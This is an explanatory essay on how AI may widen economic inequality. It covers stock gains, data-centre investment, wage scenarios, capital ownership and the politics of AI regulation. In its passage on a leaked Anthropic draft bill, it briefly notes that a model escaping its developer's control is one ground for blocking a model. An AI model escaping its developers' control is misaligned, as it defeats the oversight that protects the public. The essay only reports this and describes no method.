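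There is good evidence that early AI tools narrowed gaps in output between workers, but little that AI has narrowed gaps in pay. Even if pay gaps within occupations did narrow, this could be a bad sign for beginners. Suppose an office has four juniors on $25 an hour and four seniors on $50, and it stops replacing juniors who leave. Eventually only the four seniors will remain and the pay gap will be gone, although nobody got a raise and the people the office would once have hired may have no wage.

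### How AI made shareholders richer

Share prices can rise long before a technology changes anyone's work, because they depend on profits that investors expect in the future. A simple formula for the value of a company is

value = next year's profit ÷ (return investors require − expected growth of profit)

A company that will earn $10 billion next year is worth $200 billion if investors require a 7% annual return and expect profits to grow by 2% a year indefinitely. If they come to expect 4% growth because of AI, the value rises to $333 billion. Its owners are two thirds richer, although the company has not replaced any workers. Investors may expect it to profit from replacing workers later, but they may equally expect it to sell more chips or win customers from a rival.

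The economist Jason Furman reports in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that since the launch of ChatGPT, seven companies central to the AI boom have more than tripled in value, while the rest of the stock market has risen by about half. The seven account for about two fifths of the total gain. These figures imply that the gain would have been roughly 30% smaller if the seven had only kept pace with the rest.

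Zandi estimates that American stocks rose in value by $40 trillion. Based on that figure and Zandi's estimates of who owns the stocks, the seven companies' extra rise is worth about $12 trillion, and nearly $11 trillion of it went to the top tenth of households. These figures are only a rough guide to AI's contribution, because some of the seven would have outperformed even without AI, and AI also raised the value of other companies, such as electricity suppliers.

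Shareholders spend part of such gains, which widens the gap in spending as well as wealth. Suppose share prices rise by 30%, and households spend an extra 3 cents a year for each dollar their shares gain. A household with $2 million in shares would then spend $18,000 more a year, and one with $10,000 would spend $90 more, even if their pay grew at the same rate.

Using the Federal Reserve's large model of the American economy, Furman estimated that the stock boom that came with AI has raised GDP by about 0.3% and lowered unemployment by about 0.2 percentage points. So some of the benefit reached people who own no shares, through jobs in the places where shareholders spend.

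An extra 0.3% of GDP is about $100 billion a year. Even if the top fifth of households did all that spending, it would be less than 1% of their annual spending. Zandi estimates that their real spending grew by nearly 4% a year for three years. The effect on their spending is probably larger than $100 billion, because some of what they buy comes from abroad and higher interest rates hold back other purchases. Still, on these figures AI has widened the gap in wealth much more than the gap in spending.

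### Data centres and the investment they displace

American companies now spend about $840 billion a year on data centres and the equipment inside them, or 2.5% of GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumes that three quarters of the extra equipment and construction came from abroad. GDP counts only what a country produces, so the direct contribution is

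1.3% − 1.0% imported = 0.3%

In the simulation, the data centres alone also end up raising GDP by about 0.3%, after allowing for knock-on spending and higher interest rates. Together with the stock boom, they have raised it by 0.6% and lowered unemployment by 0.3 percentage points. Furman stresses that this is one model. It leaves out any productivity gains from AI, which he considers debatable and not large so far.

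In *AI Versus Everything Else*, Paul Krugman (2026) argues that data centres are now crowding out investment in the rest of the economy. When an economy is near full employment, heavy borrowing for one purpose pushes up interest rates and makes other projects unprofitable. Krugman is more concerned with this lost investment than with the short-run boost from building data centres.

The consequences for workers depend on how few people data centres employ. A typical AI training centre costs $8.2 billion, according to Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*. Krugman (2026), in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, sets this beside the average of about $700,000 in buildings and equipment per American worker:

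$8.2 billion ÷ $700,000 = about 11,700 workers

The data centre itself employs 50 to 150 people once it is running. Krugman extends the calculation to the more than $10 trillion that Van Nieuwerburgh expects companies to spend by 2032, and concludes that this capital will employ roughly ten million fewer workers than it would have elsewhere. He expects wages to grow more slowly as a result, because employers would have less reason to compete for staff, but he does not expect ten million more people to be unemployed. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026), he adds that labour's share of income, which was already falling, would then fall faster.

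Other investment has shrunk. Private investment excluding data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, according to Furman. Over the past year, real spending on building factories fell by 22%, and on offices and warehouses by 13% each. The trade figures also support Krugman. To invest more without saving more or cutting other investment, a country must borrow more from abroad, which widens its trade deficit. But America's overall trade balance has hardly changed.

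AI may not have caused the whole decline. Remote work reduced the need for offices, and factory construction was falling from a peak that government subsidies had helped to create. The effect is also still small. A fall of 0.7% of GDP is about $235 billion a year, which would equip about 340,000 workers at $700,000 each, or 0.2% of the American workforce. Krugman gets his figure of ten million by assuming that, for years, every dollar spent on data centres will displace a dollar of other investment. So far, other investment has fallen by about half as much as data-centre spending has risen above its trend.

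As recently as June, Krugman doubted that AI would do much harm to labour, but he changed his mind because of the scale of the spending. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, thinks Krugman underrates new technology, and recalls his 1998 forecast that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine. People did gain a great deal from the internet as consumers. Such gains matter for living standards, but wage and wealth figures mostly exclude them, so consumer gains cannot show whether AI is widening the K.

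### Ownership and the upper arm

If the recent gains at the top come mainly from rising share prices, they are not evidence that AI has displaced workers. Beginners' difficulty finding office jobs is evidence of displacement, but it affects too few people to explain much of the gap between the two arms of the K. AI also cannot explain why labour's share of income began to fall more than two decades ago.

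AI still contributed to the rise in wealth, because these companies would be worth less without it. But it widened the gap between households only because the top tenth owned most of the shares. If the $12 trillion belonged entirely to American households, the top tenth gained about $800,000 each on average and the rest about $10,000. If every household had owned the same number of shares, each would have gained about $90,000, and AI would have made wealth more equal in percentage terms.

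Taxes have done little to change this so far, since American shareholders owe nothing on a gain until they sell. Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, argues that AI would have done less damage in the 1950s or 1960s, when taxes were more progressive and antitrust policy was stronger. This is a thought experiment, but the distribution of share ownership supports part of it. A heavier tax on capital gains would have left the top tenth with less of the $11 trillion once they sold, though it would not have helped a graduate whose would-be first employer used a language model instead of hiring them.

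## Forecasting AI's effects under each explanation

Suppose a medical practice with five doctors buys an AI assistant that can do much of their work. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Separating AI’s Technological Problems From its Capitalism Problems*, point out that the doctors could spend the time they save with patients, or the managers could use the same software to give one doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four. Someone who thinks technology caused the earlier divergence would forecast AI's effects mainly from what the assistant can do, while someone who blames institutions would first ask who runs the practice and whether anyone can stop them from firing four doctors.

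### Forecasts from tasks and forecasts from power

The task model that Acemoglu and Restrepo applied to the years since 1980 can also be used to forecast how AI will affect pay in different occupations. Suppose AI takes over 20% of accountants' tasks and 2% of electricians', and output grows by 8%. In the simplest version of the model, accountants' pay falls by 12% and electricians' pay rises by 6%. The calculation doesn't include unions or taxes, so the forecast is the same for Denmark and Texas if firms there use AI in the same way.

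The hard part is knowing which tasks AI will automate. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that current models differ widely on which occupations are vulnerable. AI's effect on inequality can also change direction as the technology improves. In the model in *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026), workers either do a task themselves or hand it to a machine, and in many cases better machines first reduce inequality and then increase it. A mediocre tool helps only the workers who are worse than it at the task, so they catch up. Once the tool is better than nearly everyone, pay depends on the tasks it can't do, and some people are much better at those than others.

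An institutional forecast depends on competition, bargaining, ownership and tax, and much less on whether the software reviews contracts or X-rays. A law firm that charges $1,000 to review a contract might save $400 by using AI. Clients get the $400 if rival firms cut their prices. The staff get some of it if they can bargain for higher pay. The partners keep it if neither happens, unless the AI developer has so few competitors that it can raise its fee by $400. Whoever ends up with the money may owe tax on it.

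The two forecasts differ most clearly for countries that use AI in similar ways. If Swedish and American firms give AI the same tasks, the technological explanation predicts similar changes in pay and in the labour share, while the institutional one predicts that ordinary Swedes will do better than ordinary Americans. So far, French and American employers have both hired fewer beginners, which fits the technological explanation, but hiring is only one of the outcomes that matter. Researchers would also have to measure how firms use AI, not just how much, because strong unions might steer firms towards tools that help workers.

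Liu (刘, 2026), in *热AI，冷消费*, describes a K-shaped split in China too, in which AI and chip companies prosper but little of their profit reaches wages or household spending. Liu expects the outcome to depend on industrial, labour and welfare policy as well as on AI's technical limits. China's property slump could explain much of the weak spending, so a similar split under such different institutions may be only weak evidence that technology is the cause.

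Comparisons within a country avoid some of these problems. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters won a contract that limits how studios may use AI, while most advertising copywriters have no such contract. If copywriters' pay falls much more than screenwriters' pay, the contract may explain the difference, although scripts may also be harder to automate than advertisements.

### A third more output and no more pay

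The most detailed forecast of this kind comes from Anthropic. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model the American economy up to 2030 under three sets of assumptions, to which they attach no probabilities. "Cognitive" workers are those in management, professional, sales and office jobs. GDP and wages are compared with a 2030 without AI:

| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
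|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other jobs | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI affects about half of the tasks that cognitive workers did in 2025, and it more than doubles productivity on those tasks. Suppose the economy would have produced $100 without AI, of which workers would have received $60 and owners of capital $40. With AI it produces $132.40, and the shares in the table give

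labour income = 132.4 × 45.2% = $59.80

capital income = 132.4 × 54.8% = $72.60

Workers as a group therefore receive almost the same income as they would have without AI, while capital income rises by 81%. Korinek and colleagues add up the wage bills directly and find labour income 0.5% higher, which makes no practical difference. The average wage can still rise by 9.7% because it covers only people with jobs, and about 8% fewer people have one.

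In this scenario, total pay in cognitive jobs would fall by 31% and total pay in other jobs would rise by nearly the same dollar amount, so electricians, for example, would gain on managers. Most of the people who lost ground after 1980 had no degree, and many of them would catch up.

Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore cognitive workers' income to what it would have been. In the example, this is about $12 of the extra $32. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic concludes that policymakers "should get ready to spend". But the model leaves out politics, so it shows only that there would be enough money for the transfer.

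The model also leaves out unions, markups and monopsony, since it assumes competitive markets. Even so, Korinek and colleagues get very different results for the same AI when they change their assumptions about the rest of the economy. In the extreme scenario, the average wage ends up 9.2% lower than without AI if owners can hardly add capital when returns rise, but 30.1% higher if they can add as much as they like at the usual return. Institutions matter here even though the model doesn't include them, because building permits, electricity grids and taxes affect how easily firms can add capital.

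The model also contains a version of the trade-off Krugman proposed in 1994 between falling pay in America and unemployment in Europe. If cognitive wages adjust freely in the extreme scenario, they fall 42% below their level without AI, and only 2.6% of cognitive workers are unemployed. If wages hardly adjust, they end up 2.8% above that level, but 24% of cognitive workers are unemployed. Protecting pay mainly reduces employment in this model, partly because it assumes competitive markets, in which employers have no spare profit to share. Where an employer has monopsony power, a wage floor can raise pay without reducing employment, up to a point.

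The worst combination for workers is widespread AI that isn't very good. In one version, AI spreads as it does in the substantial scenario, but it mostly replaces people and creates no new tasks for them, and the supply of capital is limited. GDP rises by 7.2%, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of the gain.

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose typical expectations imply something close to the substantial scenario. In that scenario the labour share falls by about four percentage points in four years, nearly as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980 on the measure they cite.

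### Who owns the machines

A larger capital share makes the rich richer only if the rich own the capital. Take the extreme scenario and suppose that the top tenth of households earn 30% of all labour income. Their share of total income then depends on how much of the capital they own:

| Top tenth's share of capital | Share of income without AI | Share of income with extreme AI |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 46% | 52% |
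| 10% | 22% | 19% |

The first row roughly matches the United States, where the top tenth hold about 70% of household wealth. In the second row the technology is unchanged but every household has the same wealth, and AI makes incomes more equal.

An IMF working paper shows how much of the difference between AI and earlier automation could come simply from who is exposed. Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), in *AI Adoption and Inequality*, used British survey data from 2016 to 2020. About 60% of workers at the 90th percentile of income were in occupations highly exposed to AI, compared with 15% at the 10th percentile. Rockall and colleagues then put AI and routine automation into the same model, assuming that each affects occupations with 30% of all hours worked. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same amount to 100 when one person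 has everything:

| Change in Gini coefficient, in points | Earlier automation | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | +2.05 | −1.73 |
| Wealth | +6.89 | +7.18 |

In this model, AI narrows wage gaps because it displaces well-paid workers, but widens wealth gaps because those workers own more shares, which pay better when firms want more capital. If AI makes well-paid workers more productive as well as replacing some of their tasks, wage gaps narrow less or not at all. The survey sample excludes the self-employed, so it misses many of the business owners at the very top.

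Under the technological explanation, AI could therefore make pay more equal and wealth less equal at the same time. Judging whether this would help people on the lower arm of the K requires both the wage and wealth forecasts.

In an extended model by Rockall and colleagues, where firms decide how much AI to adopt, a 15% capital tax lowers the wealth Gini by 3.7 points and the wage Gini by 3.4, but it also lowers output by 26.9% and average wages by 11.8%. These losses are nearly twice as large as those for earlier automation, because firms give up the chance to automate expensive work.

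These estimates depend on how strongly saving and adoption respond to taxes. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, who assumed weaker responses, favoured a higher American tax on capital.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that if machines can do everything, capital will earn nearly all income and its ownership will keep concentrating, because the rich save a larger share of their income and earn higher returns. For example, a household that earns 7% a year on its wealth and saves 80% of that return nearly triples its wealth in 20 years, while one that earns 4% and saves 20% increases its wealth by 17%. Trammell and Patel conclude that a global progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme.

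Albrecht (2026) replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* by questioning the assumptions, including those about how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who ultimately pays a tax on capital.

AI's effect on wages depends heavily on how easily machines can replace workers. In the standard long-run model that Korinek and colleagues describe, firms can always build more machines, so capital earns only its usual return and workers receive all the gains. That result holds as long as production still requires people for something. If machines can do all the work, wages can't rise above the cost of a machine that does the same job.

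Ownership can also matter long before full automation. *When AI Levels the Playing Field* (Chen and Meng, 2026) models an economy in which AI makes individuals perform more alike while value shifts to scarce assets that complement AI. For example, if AI makes two designers equally good, more of the value may go to the employer that owns a famous brand.

Milanovic (2026), in *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI*, lists three possible responses: a guaranteed minimum income, non-resellable citizen shares in the top AI companies, and nationalisation. Timing may matter as much as the choice. Noema's *Here’s How To Share AI’s Future Wealth* argues for spreading ownership early, because people who need income support after losing their jobs would have little power to keep it adequate.

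### Where the past may mislead

Most of the evidence about institutions since 1980 concerns unions and minimum wages, which affect income through pay. Suppose stronger unions could raise everyone's pay by 10% without reducing employment. That would move 6% of national income to workers when the labour share is 60%, but only 1% when it is 10%. A 10% tax on capital income would raise 4% of national income in the first case and 9% in the second. If AI replaces most labour, ownership and taxes will matter much more than they did, and unions and minimum wages will matter less.

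A minimum wage also doesn't protect workers whose jobs a machine can do for less. If AI can do a job for $5 an hour, a $15 minimum wage gives the employer another reason to buy the AI. Unions might still delay automation or win severance pay and retraining, and they could keep lobbying on taxes as long as they have members.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) gives several reasons why AI may differ from earlier automation. Earlier machines took over physical work, and people moved into work that required more thinking. AI takes over the thinking, so displaced workers may have no more mentally demanding work to move into. One system can also do many kinds of work and spread worldwide at once, which could give a few developers unusual market power. For example, once a firm has dismissed its accountants and rebuilt its operations around one AI system, the developer can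 raise the price and take much of the saving.

Carvalho presents this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic. The part about market power depends on cheap rivals not catching up. If anyone can run a capable model at low cost, the developers' profits shrink and more of the gain goes to their customers. Carvalho thinks large profits might then go to companies that build applications on the models, much as Google and Amazon profited more from the internet than the makers of network equipment did.

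Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect less abrupt effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on those abilities. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, many people will keep their jobs for longer than the extreme scenario implies, and bargaining over pay will remain important. They urge institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

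In *Technology, Capital and Skills*, Krugman (2026) was already increasingly worried in June that AI would devalue many traditional skills. Data-centre spending later changed his mind about the threat to labour, but he has stressed ownership throughout. *The New Inequality* (Krugman, 2026) argues that education explains rising inequality between about 1980 and 2000 at most, and that since then income has shifted to a small group who live mainly off their assets. If that is right, the years after 2000 are a better guide to AI than the 1980s.

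### If employers no longer need workers

Workers' political influence has depended partly on their usefulness. Carvalho argues that European elites extended the vote and paid for schools and welfare because they feared unrest and needed healthy, educated workers. If AI and robots could replace workers, strikes would no longer stop production, and the rich would have less reason to pay for schools. Governments would also lose income tax just as more people needed support, and might have to bargain with AI companies over who pays for what.

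*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models a similar worry. Automation raises capital's share of income, which makes workers more likely to revolt. A government that acts for the owners of capital can respond by limiting automation, sharing income or repressing workers. Sharing becomes more expensive as automation spreads, while repression costs a fixed share of output.

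Suppose repression costs 10% of output. If capital's share is 40% and the owners can keep the peace by giving up 5% of output, they will share. If capital's share reaches 70% and keeping the peace would require giving up 14%, they will choose repression. Repression also lets them automate more without fear of revolt. In the full model, most economies eventually end up under repression unless it is very expensive or the threat of revolt is very weak. In an extension that begins with a democracy, the owners come to support a coup.

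The model shows only that this outcome is possible. It assumes a government that represents only the owners of capital, which is much of what a theory of capture would have to prove. Acemoglu and colleagues cite another model, by Roy and Saha, in which workers vote and one possible result is full automation with generous redistribution. Governments have responded in both ways. The Mexican state met miners' fears of displacement with repression, while the American authorities responded to the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 by finding new ways to compensate miners.

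Voting rights don't depend on being useful to an employer. Retired people can't strike, but elected governments still pay them pensions. Norway shares its oil income widely although few Norwegians produce oil. However, Norway was a stable democracy before it found any, which suggests that it matters whether democracy comes before the wealth. Displaced workers may also use their votes to demand change. Krugman allows that AI's effects might provoke a pushback against oligarchy, and a research review that Acemoglu and colleagues cite found that people who lose out to new technology tend to turn against the political status quo. That could lead to redistribution, but it could also bring to power politicians who have no interest in it.

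### The fight over AI law

If the capture explanation is right, governments will keep taxing capital lightly as its share grows and will leave AI companies largely unregulated, even if most voters want something else. *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* argues that AI's huge need for capital has increased the technology sector's interest in regulatory capture. The current contest over AI law gives some early evidence on whether the sector is succeeding.

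AI companies and investors have spent money to influence elections. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a campaign fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards. The two groups want different laws, so their spending partly cancels out, but both depend on money from the AI industry.

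Much of the dispute is over whether federal law should override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Large parts of the industry wanted the provision, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That is strong evidence against the idea that AI companies can buy whatever laws they want. The dispute continued after this defeat, however, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

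California's record is similarly mixed. Its governor vetoed a strict AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 after many technology companies opposed it, and signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. The companies may have caused the veto, but some academics and Democratic members of Congress also opposed SB 1047.

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court. The bill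 would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

Companies could also pay the outside evaluators who checked their models, provided the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Hashim thought the draft read as though business interests had won out over safety.

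Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft translated ideas the company had advocated for months into a bill, and that it left out some things the company would like in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that a company that circulates a bill is in effect asking for its contents. Within four days of the leak, Anthropic told lawmakers that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

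凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) reports that in December the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the clause had been too broad and said federal rules should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed. He also promised to support mandatory testing and audits, and waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build better AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that he had not read the draft and that some congressional offices had asked for it.

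Such a request shows real access, since few citizens' groups get to draft the law that would govern them. It could also reflect a shortage of expertise in Congress. The rest of the episode fits capture less well. A public backlash made the company retreat, a stricter bipartisan bill already existed, and Amodei was asking for more federal regulation than Congress had passed. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a "chilly reception" for his proposals outside Anthropic.

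A company can ask for regulation out of self-interest, though. If safety rules cost every developer $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a firm with $10 billion in sales and 20% for one with $50 million. Companies that want no rules can also win by keeping Congress deadlocked, especially if the courts strike down state laws. That would be the kind of policy drift Hacker and Pierson describe.

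The draft bill is also only indirect evidence about the K-shaped economy, because it deals with catastrophic accidents and attacks, not with wages, ownership or tax. Anthropic (2026) does address those subjects in its economic policy framework, which says the central challenge is to share AI's gains widely, but a company can say that without giving anything up. A Fortune article on the economist Joseph Stiglitz argues that the people driving AI adoption are also leading efforts to shrink the public institutions that could cushion its effects. A vote on taxing capital gains or giving citizens shares in AI companies would test the political capture explanation more directly, particularly if legislators who received AI money voted differently from similar colleagues who did not.
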